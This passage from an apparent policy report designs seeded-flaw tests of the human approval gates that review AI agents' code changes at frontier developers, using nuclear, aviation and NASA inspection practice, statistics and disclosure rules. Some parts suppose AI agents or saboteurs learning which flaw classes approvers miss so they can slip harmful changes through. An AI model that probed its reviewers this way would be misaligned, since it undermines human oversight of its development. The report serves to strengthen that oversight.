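The formula slightly overestimates the number of tests needed, because inspectors never pick the same gate twice and so the escapes aren't quite independent. For 5 bad gates in 50, an exact calculation gives 18 tests instead of 19. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Investigation of Revised Sampling Method for on-site National Safeguards Inspection*, found the same kind of overestimate at a South Korean nuclear fuel plant. They explain that inspectors adopted the approximation so they could work out sample sizes on hand-held calculators, but an AI inspectorate can use the exact calculation.

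To expose a bad gate, inspectors must select it and the test must reveal that it is bad. For the same reason, the IAEA combines the chance of selecting a faulty item with the chance of identifying the fault. The earlier test, which requires at least 4 catches out of 10, exposes a rubber-stamped gate about 99% of the time, so testing 19 gates this way would expose at least one of the five bad gates about 92% of the time. A cheaper test that exposed a bad gate only half the time would reduce that figure to 66%.

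Rubber-stamping has no equivalent of the IAEA's "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material needed to make a bomb, because careless review at a single gate could be enough to let a disastrous change through. Every year, the inspectorate should therefore test all the gates that control the largest training runs and choose at random only among the rest. If it finds a bad gate, it should test more of the others, as the IAEA does with follow-up samples when it finds a defect.

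The IAEA's detection goals date from 1977, when an advisory group proposed numbers for the amount of material that matters, the time available to detect a diversion, and the probabilities of detection and false alarm. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the group called these numbers provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not requirements. The IAEA accepted them on those terms and later put them in its glossary. An AI inspectorate could also begin with provisional numbers, but should set a date for reviewing them.

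Nuclear inspectors protect states from false accusations more strongly than they guarantee detection. The IAEA generally sets the chance of a false alarm in its statistical tests at a small value such as 1%, but at its low detection level it aims for only a 20% chance of catching a diversion. Lee and colleagues report that it accepts a higher chance of missing a diversion in states it considers more credible and at less sensitive facilities. A false alarm about missing plutonium could start an international crisis. Failing a seeded-flaw test is less serious because it shows poor review, not necessarily bad faith, so an AI inspectorate can accept wrongly failing more than 1% of adequate reviews. The inspectorate has no good reason to start by testing some developers less than others, since none yet has a record under such an agreement.

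### Where the pass mark could come from

The lowest defensible pass mark is one that rubber-stamping approvers would almost never reach, such as the 4 out of 10 mentioned earlier. Developers could hardly object to it, but too many weak reviewers would reach it for it to be more than a minimum.

The inspectorate could instead require approvers to catch at least as many of the planted flaws as a panel of skilled outside engineers given the same set. This pass mark adjusts automatically for difficulty, since a harder set of flaws lowers both scores. It is also fair to the approvers, because they don't have to do better than experts.

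However, experts may themselves miss too many flaws. The experiments described earlier found that reviewers often catch half of the planted flaws or fewer, and EPRI's experienced weld inspectors often failed at the first attempt. If the panel catches 50% of severe flaws, a developer whose approvers match it lets the other half into its training runs. The comparison also needs many flaws. If the panel and the approvers each catch 15 of 30, the true gap between them could be as large as about 25 percentage points in either direction, by a simple calculation that treats the two results as independent.

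A mark could also come from the harm that governments are willing to tolerate. The number of flawed changes that get through in a year is roughly

(flawed changes submitted) × (1 − catch rate) × (share that later safeguards miss).

If AI agents submit 200 changes with serious flaws in a year and approvers catch 90% of them, 20 are approved. If a later safeguard stops 90% of those, two reach a training run. Without a later safeguard, approvers would have to catch 99.5% of the flawed changes to let only one through, and inspectors would need to see them catch 598 planted flaws in a row to show that rate with 95% confidence.

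Aviation relies on this kind of calculation. The chance of a catastrophic failure in a commercial aircraft must be no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. Iowa State University's *Reliably Detected Flaw Size* explains that an inspection that finds 90% of cracks of a given size reduces the risk from them only about tenfold. The remaining safety must come from other measures, such as stronger parts or repeated inspections.

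The weakness of this approach is that nobody knows how many flawed changes AI agents submit. The inspectorate can estimate the number by dividing the genuine flaws that approvers stopped by the catch rate, as in the opening example, but only if seeded and genuine flaws are equally hard to catch. Governments would also have to agree on how much harm is tolerable. Such agreements are normal in commerce, where customers and suppliers can agree on the largest share of defective goods allowed in a delivery, according to the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans*. Agreement will be much harder to reach when the harm could cross borders and some governments worry about it more than others.

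Even so, tolerable harm is the best basis for the pass mark on severe flaws, because the agreement requires approval to prevent harm. The panel of skilled reviewers can then help check whether people can reach that mark. If governments need a 95% catch rate and the best reviewers manage 60%, lowering the mark to 60% would certify a process that is too weak. The developer should instead submit smaller changes, allow more time for review or add other safeguards until the remaining risk is acceptable.

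Developers might ask for a rule that prescribes the review procedure instead of setting a catch rate. The nuclear industry tried this. Its early code gave detailed instructions for ultrasonic inspection, on the assumption that inspectors who followed them would find the cracks. In 1975, after leaks from cracked pipes in boiling-water reactors, the NRC shut down every reactor of that type for inspection. Experiments in the following years showed that the prescribed methods were unreliable. Researchers then wrote an improved procedure and trained inspection teams to use it, but the teams did little better in blind tests. That experience persuaded the industry to test inspectors on known cracks, under rules it first published in 1989.

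### Separate marks for severity and false alarms

Inspectors score each flaw class separately, so each class also needs its own pass mark. Separate marks increase the number of flaws the inspectorate needs to plant. With three classes and 30 flaws in each, it needs 90.

More classes also make the whole test harder to pass. In the weld inspectors' test, candidates must find cracks and avoid reporting cracks in sound metal, and the NRC multiplies the chances of passing each part to get the chance of passing both. Suppose a developer's true catch rate is 90% in each of three classes. It has an 82% chance of catching at least 26 of 30 flaws in any one class, but only a 56% chance of doing so in all three. The agreement should therefore use a few broad classes and demand very high catch rates only for the most severe.

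The pass rule also needs a limit on false alarms, for the reasons given earlier. Ajay Koshti, a NASA engineer who works on finding flaws in spacecraft parts, wants such a limit because false alarms raise costs and delay schedules. Koshti (2019) calculates the false-alarm rate with the same type of confidence interval used above for 18 out of 20. The earlier example of 4 false alarms in 80 clean changes gives an interval of about 1% to 12%, which is too wide to show whether a developer is under a limit of, say, 8%.

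Clean changes take little work to include, because inspectors can use the developer's ordinary changes and an adjudicator needs to review only those that the approvers stop. With 10 false alarms in 200 clean changes, the interval for the false-alarm rate narrows to about 2% to 9%.

### Pooling results over time

Seeded flaws are expensive, so the inspectorate should combine results across tests to learn as much as possible from each flaw. If approvers catch 57 of 60 severe flaws in a year, inspectors can say with 95% confidence that the true catch rate is above about 88%. If approvers keep up the same rate for three years, catching 171 of 180, that lower bound rises to about 91%.

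The drawback is that a pooled result changes slowly. Suppose inspectors plant 10 severe flaws every quarter. The approvers catch 9 in each of the first three quarters. In the fourth, their manager doubles their workload and they catch 4. The approval process has collapsed, but the total for the year is 31 of 40, or 78%, which looks mediocre rather than alarming.

It would help if inspectors investigated every quarter in which approvers catch 5 or fewer of the 10 planted flaws. If approvers normally catch 90% of flaws, this rule would lead to a needless investigation only about once in 600 quarters. If the true rate drops to 50%, inspectors would have about a 62% chance of noticing in the first quarter after the drop. A low result should lead to an investigation, not an automatic failure, because ten flaws are too few for a final judgment.

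NRC found that combining many inspectors' test results gives a much better estimate of qualified inspectors' general performance than any one person's test. An AI inspectorate could similarly pool results across developers to estimate how well the industry's approvers catch each class of flaw, but it should not use that average to excuse a particular developer.

### Related flaws and reviewers who miss the same things

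All the calculations so far assume that catching one flaw says nothing about the chance of catching the next. The earlier example of ten variations on one trick showed how badly this can fail. More often, flaws will be partly related. If they come in groups of *m*, and *ρ* measures how strongly catches within a group go together (from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), then *n* flaws provide about as much information as

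*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

unrelated ones. With 30 flaws in groups of three and a *ρ* of 0.5, the inspectors effectively have 15. They can estimate *ρ* from earlier tests and should plant more flaws to compensate, or preferably write flaws that have less in common.

Approvers also differ, so a developer could average 90% with half of its approvers catching 99% of flaws and the other half 81%. NASA faced a similar problem when it set standard sizes for the cracks that its inspectors can reliably find. *A Survey of NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation (NDE)* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2022) explains that the original aim was to find sizes at which 95% of inspectors, not just the average one, would meet the 90% standard. An AI inspectorate could give every approver several planted flaws over a year or two, and look at weak individual results even when the developer as a whole passes.

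Many developers will respond to a poor result by adding a second reviewer. If two reviewers each catch 80% of flaws independently, both miss only 4%, so together they catch 96%. But colleagues often share the same training, tools and assumptions, so they tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose neither reviewer would notice 15% of the flaws, and each catches 94% of the rest. Each still catches 80% overall, but together they catch only about 85%. The inspectorate should therefore measure the catch rate of the final decision at the gate and never calculate a joint rate from individual ones.

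### The cost of writing enough flaws

If a convincing flaw takes an expert three days to write and check, the 299 flaws needed to show a 99% catch rate would take one person about four years. Doing that for three flaw classes would take about twelve years, and by then the flaws would be out of date.

The engineers who designed the weld test also rejected large tests, partly because of the cost of the metal samples and the time candidates would need. To compensate, they tested the inspection procedure far more heavily than each inspector. According to the NRC, a procedure has to pass a blind test of 30 or more flaws without a miss, and then each inspector who uses it takes a much smaller test.

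The inspectorate could use a large reference package to test an AI developer's whole review procedure, including its instructions, search tools, AI assistants and time limits. If eight developers share a package with 60 flaws, the work per developer is the same as writing 7 or 8 flaws for each. Smaller in-stream tests of everyday review would still need flaws written for each developer, but only dozens a year.

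### Marks that go out of date

NASA's crack sizes show that a number can stay in use for decades. The agency introduced them in the early 1970s for the space shuttle. Parker and colleagues traced their history and found that some came from measurements, some from undocumented engineering judgments, and some from unidentified sources. The main early analysis also had mathematical errors. Until 2022, NASA had no established way to revise the sizes as equipment improved. X-ray inspection had meanwhile gone digital, but its standard sizes still came from tests on film five decades earlier, according to NASA.

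Seeded flaws will go out of date much faster. As AI agents write longer and more complicated changes, genuine flaws will become harder to notice. Approvers could keep catching 90% of seeded flaws written in last year's style while missing a growing share of the new genuine ones. Better AI assistants could also raise the catch rate without any improvement in human review.

A pass should therefore expire after a year, or sooner if a new model starts writing most of the changes or the developer replaces its review tools. The developer wouldn't always have to repeat the full test. According to the NRC, a demonstration on a smaller set of flaws is often enough when makers of ultrasonic equipment revise their hardware or software.

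If catch rates fall because the changes have become harder to follow, developers will ask for a lower pass mark. The inspectorate should keep the mark and require developers to make their changes easier to review, because a missed flaw is no less harmful than before. It would be unfair to blame the approvers, who may be working as well as ever.

There are sometimes good reasons to lower a pass mark. In May 2026, ASNT's *NASA Explores Data-Driven Approach to Risk-Informed NDE for Spaceflight Hardware* reported that NASA was looking at whether it could drop some inspections of spacecraft parts without increasing risk. Similarly, if an AI developer shows that a later safeguard reliably stops a class of flaw, the inspectorate could accept a lower catch rate for that class.

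### An illustrative pass rule

This rule is an invented illustration, and its numbers would need testing before anyone relied on them. It applies to a developer whose six approval gates together handle thousands of changes a year. Over the year, inspectors plant five severe and five moderate flaws at each gate, or 30 of each in total. The flaws are as unrelated as the writers can make them. Inspectors also score 200 clean changes.

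| What inspectors count | Result needed |
|---|---|
| All flaws at each gate | At least 4 of 10 caught at every gate |
| Severe flaws across all gates | 28 or more of 30 caught is a pass, and 23 or fewer is a failure |
| Severe flaws, if the first result is 24 to 27 | Inspectors plant 30 more, and approvers must catch at least 52 of the 60 |
| Moderate flaws across all gates | At least 20 of 30 caught |
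| Clean changes | No more than 16 of 200 wrongly stopped |

Each gate has its own floor because an average can hide one bad gate, especially at a developer with many gates. If 19 gates catch 95% of flaws and a twentieth catches 10%, the overall rate is still 91%.

The two-stage rule for severe flaws makes fewer errors than "26 of 30", although it asks for the same share of catches in the end:

| True catch rate for severe flaws | Chance of passing "26 of 30" | Chance of passing the two-stage rule |
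|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 26% | 14% |
| 90% | 82% | 86% |
| 95% | 98% | 99.7% |

A developer that catches 95% of severe flaws would need the second set of 30 only about 19% of the time. One that catches 80% or 90% would need it more than half the time, and the extra evidence is most useful at those catch rates.

The pass marks for moderate flaws and false alarms are less strict. A process that catches 80% of moderate flaws passes that part 97% of the time, and one that catches half passes 5% of the time. A process with an underlying false-alarm rate of 5% passes the false-alarm part 98% of the time, and one with a rate of 12% passes about 5% of the time. A developer that catches 95% of severe flaws and 80% of moderate flaws, with a 5% false-alarm rate, would pass the whole test about 95% of the time. If it caught only 80% of severe flaws, that would fall to about 13%.

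At three days per flaw, the test would take 180 to 270 days of expert work a year for each developer, which an international body could fund. But the test provides a fairly weak guarantee. If a developer passed, inspectors could say with 95% confidence only that it catches more than about 76% of severe flaws like those in the test. If AI agents submitted 200 such flaws a year, human reviewers could still approve up to about 48, so a government that could tolerate only one or two would have to insist on strong additional safeguards.

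## Reporting results without revealing designs

Governments need a developer's result to decide whether their rivals are keeping the agreement, but the same result could show anyone hoping to get a harmful change past the approvers where review is weakest. The inspectorate can't easily inform governments without also informing these people, because a document that goes to dozens of governments will probably reach the press.

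In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe a transparency-security tradeoff, in which states fear that the openness needed to demonstrate compliance will make them less secure. They consider it the central political challenge for some AI agreements. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that verification without enough restraint could expose sensitive information, especially models, data and code.

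### What a result can give away

The planted change is the most obvious leak. A convincing in-stream flaw is a realistic change with something wrong in it, so anyone who reads it may learn how the developer filters data or trains its models. Even the name of a flaw class, such as "faulty rewards in the training of chip-design agents", can reveal a project that competitors may not know about. A more general name, such as "safety-test questions in the training data", could apply to any developer.

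A saboteur can learn from a low catch rate which class of flaw to try. In the earlier example with three flaw classes, approvers caught 95%, 60% and 20%. A saboteur who picked a class at random would get past them 42% of the time. One who had seen the rates would choose to falsify an experiment, and would succeed 80% of the time.

Keeping the rates secret gives much less protection against the developer's own AI agents. An agent that submits changes every day can work out which kinds of change the approvers question from their decisions, without seeing a report. Withholding the rates still seems sensible, because an agent that has to learn by trial might be exposed by its failed attempts, and a published table could end up in the training data of every later model.

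Harmless-looking reports can also reveal something when readers combine them. If the inspectorate publishes a running total of 48 flaws caught out of 50, and three months later 52 out of 60, anyone who kept the first report can see that the approvers caught only 4 of the last 10. If it publishes a joint total for two developers, each can subtract its own result to get the other's. Leaving out a name can also be informative. When the Algerian police laboratory disappeared from the OPCW's list after it received an F, readers could guess why.

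Whoever stores the results becomes a target too. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at its expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive but treated both incidents as near misses. A body that held a record of every frontier developer's weak points would attract much more capable attackers, so the details should stay on each developer's premises.

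### Four levels of disclosure

Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, has published guidance that distinguishes three audiences. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends openness by default, with more detail for trusted bodies such as governments, and the most for developers, who have to fix what evaluators find. A treaty needs another level, because some of the governments that receive results will be rivals of the developer's own:

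| Level | What these people must decide | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| On-site team | Whether each flaw was fair and whether the approver caught it | The changes, the answer key and the approvers' reasons |
| Inspectorate | Whether the developer passed, and what to test next | Counts by gate and flaw class, workloads, and signed statements from the on-site team |
| Member states | Whether to trust the agreement | The result for each requirement, the confidence bound, incidents and unsettled disputes |
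| Public | Whether developers and inspectors are doing their jobs | One page per developer, in a fixed format |

Reporting to member states will cause the most arguments. A government will demand proof if its developer fails, and rival governments will demand it if the developer passes. The inspectorate shouldn't send them the code, but it could let the doubting government choose an expert from a list both sides have approved. That expert could examine the disputed flaw on the developer's premises and report only a conclusion.

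### A one-page public report

This invented report uses the illustrative pass rule set out earlier, for a developer with six approval gates:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Period | January to December |
| Gates tested | 6 of 6 |
| Severe flaws | Passed on the first set: 28 to 30 of 30 caught |
| Moderate flaws | Passed: 20 or more of 30 caught |
| Weakest gate | Passed: at least 4 of 10 caught at every gate |
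| Confidence bound | 95% confidence that approvers catch more than 80% of severe flaws like these |
| False alarms | Passed: 4% to 8% of 200 clean changes wrongly stopped |
| Workload | Normal during the test |
| Incidents | One seeded change got past the first safeguard, and the second stopped it; none reached training |
| Not tested in-stream | Flaws that would be too dangerous if they ran |
| Withheld | Catch rates by flaw class and by gate |
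| Second reader | Saw the full results and considers this page a fair summary |

The inspectorate's own copy would give exact figures: 28 severe flaws caught, 23 moderate flaws caught, and 11 clean changes wrongly stopped. It would also record that both missed severe flaws were falsified experiments, a class in which the inspectors had planted only six. That detail would interest a saboteur, but four catches out of six is weak evidence, because the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 96%. Five years of such figures would be much more useful to them.

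The public loses very little from seeing a range for severe flaws instead of an exact count, because the range begins at the pass mark. A reader who knows only that approvers caught at least 28 of 30 can calculate the same 80% bound as one who knows they caught exactly 28. Publishing the bound also stops readers from overinterpreting small differences. ISED wants almost all AI evaluations to report confidence intervals.

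Incidents need a fixed place on the page, since a headline rating can draw attention away from them. When Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August, most press coverage led with the report's higher estimate of the risk from misaligned AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) treated a different disclosure as the most serious, a failure from May 2025 to April 2026 in filters meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The report disclosed this failure despite being redacted, but not until its fourth section.

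### Airport screeners and nuclear guards

A bad test result can become public even when officials keep it secret, as happened with American airport screening. On June 1, 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The investigators worked for the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees the screeners' agency, the Transportation Security Administration. One investigator set off an alarm, but the screener who patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back. The department reassigned the agency's acting head the day the story ran. It kept the details classified, and the inspector general later published only a short summary.

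The public therefore learned that screeners had caught 3 of 70 planted threats, or 4%. If those tests were a random sample, the true catch rate was probably between about 1% and 12%, which is very poor even at the top of the range. But outsiders could not tell what the investigators had carried, how they had hidden it, or whether the people, the machines or the procedures were at fault. They also had no false-alarm rate. Even the number of airports was unclear, because ABC News wrote of dozens and the inspector general, John Roth, later told Congress that his staff had tested eight.

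When investigators ran new tests in 2017, the official summary again gave no rate, and ABC News reported a failure rate of around 80%. That might mean screeners had improved, or the second set of tests was easier. The leak helped hold officials to account and didn't include instructions for smuggling a bomb, but an official page with a bound on the rate, a false-alarm rate and a note on the tests' difficulty would have informed people better. If an inspectorate publishes no results, somebody else will probably publish its most alarming number.

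The NRC has a more deliberate system for nuclear power plants. At least once every three years, a team of mock attackers tries to get into each plant and "destroy" enough equipment to damage the reactor's core. A 2005 law requires the NRC to report the results to Congress every year in classified and unclassified versions. The unclassified version gives the number of inspections, how often the guards failed to protect the equipment, and how serious the weaknesses were. It doesn't name the plants that did badly or describe how the attackers got in. If inspectors find a serious weakness, they make sure the plant has at least a temporary fix in place before they leave.

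The public can use these reports to check that the exercises take place and to track the industry's record over the years. People who live near a plant learn far less about it. The NRC publishes the cover letter of each security inspection report, but the letter indicates only whether any problem was above the lowest level of seriousness. Readers of the totals might also overestimate the guards' everyday readiness, because plants know the exercise dates in advance.

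Reporting only totals keeps nuclear plants anonymous partly because there are more than 50 sites, so a single failure in a year doesn't identify the site. If there were eight frontier AI developers, one anonymous failure would put all eight under suspicion, and staff who changed jobs would soon reveal which one had failed. Anonymity for the verdict itself would therefore offer little protection and be unfair to the seven that passed.

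### Managed access

Inspectors may need to see something that a developer has good reason to hide. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can demand a short-notice challenge inspection of a site in another member's territory. The host can't refuse, but it can use *managed access*, a set of rules for protecting secrets during the visit. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals relevant to the convention. It may also ask inspectors to pick a number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that whatever it has hidden is innocent.

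No state asked for a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well managed access would work in a bitter dispute. There is more practical experience with its limit on chemical analysis. The OPCW's instruments can run in a "blinded" mode that compares a sample with a list of relevant chemicals and displays only the matches, which keeps a company's own compounds secret.

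At an approval gate, a scoring program could do much the same. For each seeded change, it would display the change's entry in the key, the approver's decision and her reasons. It would hide the surrounding code and replace her name with a number. To check that the program reported accurately, inspectors could choose a few records at random and see them in full, without the developer knowing beforehand which ones.

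However, code is harder to shield from view than a chemical tank. In the earlier example, a script saved a safety test's answers in a folder that the next training run would read. An inspector who could see only the script could not tell whether that mattered, because the danger came from another program. Managed access therefore works well for checking that the logged decisions match the score, but someone cleared to see the whole system still has to judge the flaw.

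### Proving a count without showing the records

A *zero-knowledge proof* is a mathematical method that can hide more than covers can. It convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a 2014 *Nature* paper, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical version for nuclear disarmament. Inspectors need to know that a warhead offered for dismantling is genuine, but any picture of its inside would reveal the design.

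As an illustration, suppose a host has two cups of 37 marbles each and wants to prove that they hold the same number without revealing it. She puts 63 marbles into each of two buckets. The inspector decides which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts 100 marbles in each. He now has some evidence that the cups held the same number, but he doesn't know what that number was.

If the cups had held 37 and 30, she could have cheated by putting 63 and 70 in the buckets, but she would have had to guess which cup he would empty into which bucket. She would guess wrong half the time, so her chance of getting away with it over five rounds, with cups and buckets freshly filled each time, would be 1 in 32.

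In the warhead proposal, a beam of neutrons passes through the warhead to a set of detectors. The host has preloaded the detectors with the negative of the image a genuine warhead would produce. A genuine warhead fills in the negative, so every detector reaches the same total and the image is blank, while a fake leaves a pattern. The inspector compares the offered warhead with a reference warhead and chooses which preloaded detectors to use with each.

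The method can show that the two warheads match, but not that the reference warhead is genuine. Inspectors need separate evidence for that, which they can get, for instance, by choosing the reference warhead themselves from a missile in service.

A similar proof could convince a foreign government that approvers caught at least *k* of *n* seeded flaws. Take *k* = 28 and *n* = 30. The on-site team has sealed each verdict, "caught" or "missed", with a kind of cryptographic commitment that allows the developer to make fresh sealed copies. Nobody else can tell which copy came from which original. The proof would go like this:

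1. The developer makes a fresh copy of all 30 sealed verdicts and shuffles the copies.
2. The foreign official tosses a coin.
3. On heads, the developer shows which copy belongs to which original, without opening any of them.
4. On tails, the developer opens 28 copies, which must all read "caught", without showing which originals they came from.
5. The two sides repeat this 20 times, with new copies each time.

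If approvers caught only 27, the developer can make 30 true copies, which fails on tails, or include a false "caught", which fails on heads. It can't prepare for both, so it passes a round at most half the time, and passes all 20 rounds less than once in a million attempts. The official never learns which flaws the approvers missed, or whether they caught 28, 29 or all 30.

The proof would establish that at least 28 of the 30 sealed verdicts read "caught" and that nobody has changed them since the on-site team sealed them. A more elaborate proof could also show that each verdict follows from the sealed answer key and the approver's log. The key would then have to define a catch in a way a computer can check, such as by naming the file the approver must point to. If a verdict depends on what the approver meant by a sentence, a person has to decide the verdict before the proof is made.

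A proof of this kind can't show that the flaws were fair, because that depends on how hard each flaw is for a competent engineer to find and what damage it would do, and neither can be calculated from the sealed verdicts. Thirty glaring errors labeled "severe" would produce just as valid a proof as 30 subtle ones. Like the commitments, the proof also can't reveal a tip-off. The team could also seal the pilot results and prove that, say, one to four of the five pilot engineers found each flaw, but the foreign government would then have to trust the pilot.

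The same limit applies to another technique that Harack and colleagues describe, a data centre that both sides have verified and that can run computations without exposing the data. It could score the full records and release only the result, but that result would be worthless if the flaws were too easy to catch. Governments are more likely to argue about the quality of the flaws than about the counting, so a signed count from a mixed on-site team is enough to start with. Cryptographers can develop the proof in the meantime.

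### Who checks the redactions

AI companies already publish risk reports with passages removed, and they sometimes let an outsider compare the two versions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied five passages that it had cut from the public version. METR considered four things:

- what kind of material Anthropic had removed, and how much;
- whether the stated reasons were right;
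- whether the cuts struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's;
- whether any cut mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

METR found the cuts reasonable overall, and they had little influence on its conclusions. But it objected that one passage Anthropic had marked as intellectual property contained none, though it was commercially sensitive. Another had been removed for "public safety", and METR thought the label should also mention operational security. It also thought some information in one passage could have been published with little harm to the company.

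This check covered only what Anthropic had written in the report and then removed. Anthropic had also answered more than two dozen questions from METR, and METR did not assess whether each piece of information it received privately belonged in the report. Some of those answers led METR to drop or soften objections, so readers have to trust METR's judgment that the answers were good. The same problem arose in an earlier review, when METR (2025) asked Anthropic to confirm assumptions on which its assessment would depend but could not publish the replies.

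Evaluators gained more freedom to publish during 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that allowed Anthropic to veto their review or redact any part of it, though Anthropic did neither. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that the terms announced in October contain no veto. METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it considers them justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they hide.

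Either those categories allowed a lot of redaction, or different terms applied to the heavily redacted November assessment mentioned earlier. In that assessment, METR described the company's right as covering any non-public information. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the hidden information. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Outside readers could have helped most with that kind of evidence.

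A public version can also mislead even when every redaction is proper. In its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

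"Not yet by a factor of 2" was a defensible summary of that estimate, but it left out how close the figure was to the threshold. "Passed" would also leave out the margin, since it would be accurate both for a developer whose approvers caught 30 of 30 severe flaws and for one that just reached 52 of 60 after winning two disputes. Whoever checks the public page should look at what was cut and compare the page's overall impression with that of the full results.

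### How much to publish

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes the best case for publishing more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, wants outside investigators to share as much of their evidence as they can, so that readers can form their own opinions. She gives three reasons. Companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately with competitors is legally and socially difficult. Scientists outside the companies have different incentives and can't contribute to safety standards without information. And the public can't tell good evaluators from bad ones if it sees only their verdicts.

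The last reason applies especially to seeded flaws. If an inspectorate published only "passed" or "failed", outsiders couldn't tell whether it was planting very easy flaws or approving the results without looking at them.

The argument against publishing everything is that some details would help competitors or attackers, and Cotra accepts that perfect openness is impossible. METR published an appendix on methods with its investigation of an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face, but not its prompts or code. ISED adds that anything published may end up in the training data of later AI models, which would spoil it as a test.

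The inspectorate can meet much of Cotra's demand with its reference packages, which contain no developer's secrets. Once it has retired a package, it can publish the flaws, the answer key and the disputes over scoring, so that any engineer can judge whether the flaws were fair. It can still keep a few changes secret for reuse, in line with ISED's advice to hold some test material back. In-stream flaws are harder to share, but their writers could publish invented equivalents with the same defect in unrelated code. Outsiders could then judge the general standard of the flaws, though not whether any particular one was fair.

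For the in-stream results themselves, the inspectorate has four ways to publish something useful and keep back the rest.

Reporting a catch rate as a band, such as "28 to 30 of 30", hides small changes that a saboteur might follow from year to year. It can also hide decline. The sample report would look the same whether approvers caught 30 moderate flaws or 20, so the inspectorate has to watch the exact figures. It should also set the bands before the test, so that no one is tempted to choose bands that make the result look better.

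**Delay.** Anthropic's August report covered events only up to a month before its release. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) thought that gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. To give a developer time to fix a weakness, the inspectorate could withhold the details until the approvers pass a new test on the same flaw class. That delay needs a limit, perhaps six months, or a developer could keep a weakness secret by never fixing it. The inspectorate shouldn't delay the verdict, because a developer that has failed may be approving its next training run that week.

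METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, and each company also got a private report. According to METR, the companies could decide which of their non-public evidence went into the public report but had no editorial control over it. Pooling results across developers in this way would work well for publishing catch rates by flaw class, since engineers everywhere could learn which flaws people tend to miss without finding out whose approvers missed them. It would work badly for verdicts, because a joint total can hide one bad developer just as an average can hide one bad gate.

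**A second reader** from outside both the developer and the inspectorate would read the full results on the developer's premises and compare them with the public page. This adds one more person who could leak, but it is the only one of the four that protects readers from a misleading summary. The check has to be compulsory. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can appoint some of the company's directors, had the power to request an outside review of the August report, but thezvi noted that the trust hadn't used that power. The second reader also needs the right to disagree in public. If she thinks the page gives a false impression, its last line should say so, and member states should get her reasons even if the public can't.

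## What inspectors may conclude from a result

A score supports conclusions only about the gates and kinds of planted flaw tested. It does not establish that humans control how a developer's AI improves, though readers who see "passed" on the developer's public page may conclude that they do. Before acting on a score, the inspectorate must reach a finding, which also depends on how the test went and what the developer did outside it.

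### Four possible findings

| Finding | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Adequate review shown | Results that reach every pass mark, fair flaws, no sign of a leak, and a normal workload |
| Inadequate review shown | A result below a pass mark, on flaws that the approvers had the information to find |
| Inconclusive | Too few usable flaws, or a fault in the test that nobody caused on purpose |
| Obstructed | Proof that someone blocked, leaked or falsified the test |

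Suppose approvers appear to have clearly failed a test, catching only 20 of 30 severe flaws, but the adjudicators then discover that a storage fault hid the relevant files in nine cases. Only 21 usable flaws remain, too few for a pass mark designed for 30, so the test is inconclusive. The inspectorate should repeat it within a few months. If the second test is also inconclusive, the developer's certificate should lapse because the burden of proof is on the developer, not because the inspectorate is accusing it of anything.

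Obstructing the test should be treated differently from failing it. Panda (2026) explains in *Trust, but P(verify)* that in nuclear verification, a state that refuses inspections is out of compliance, just like one caught breaking the rules. Baker and colleagues mention two ways to apply this to AI. Inspectors could presume that a party that won't cooperate has broken the main rule, or the agreement could make the refusal itself an offence. Making it an offence seems better here, because a developer that deletes its approval logs has broken a duty to keep them, but the deletion doesn't prove that its approvers were rubber-stamping. The penalty should be at least as heavy as the one for failing the test, or a developer that expected to fail would do better to obstruct it.

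### Incapacity and bad faith

A failed test shows that approvers missed too many flaws, which can happen for many innocent reasons. Suppose they catch 17 of 30 flaws, and each handles 40 changes a day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves an average of at most 12 minutes per change. Their result on a reference package would help show whether the workload or a lack of skill was to blame.

To show bad faith, inspectors need evidence of what people knew and did, such as a manager's order to clear the queue by Friday whatever it contained. Some cases fall between bad faith and honest error. For example, managers who learned in March that approvers were overloaded and had done nothing by September accepted bad review, even if they did not want it.

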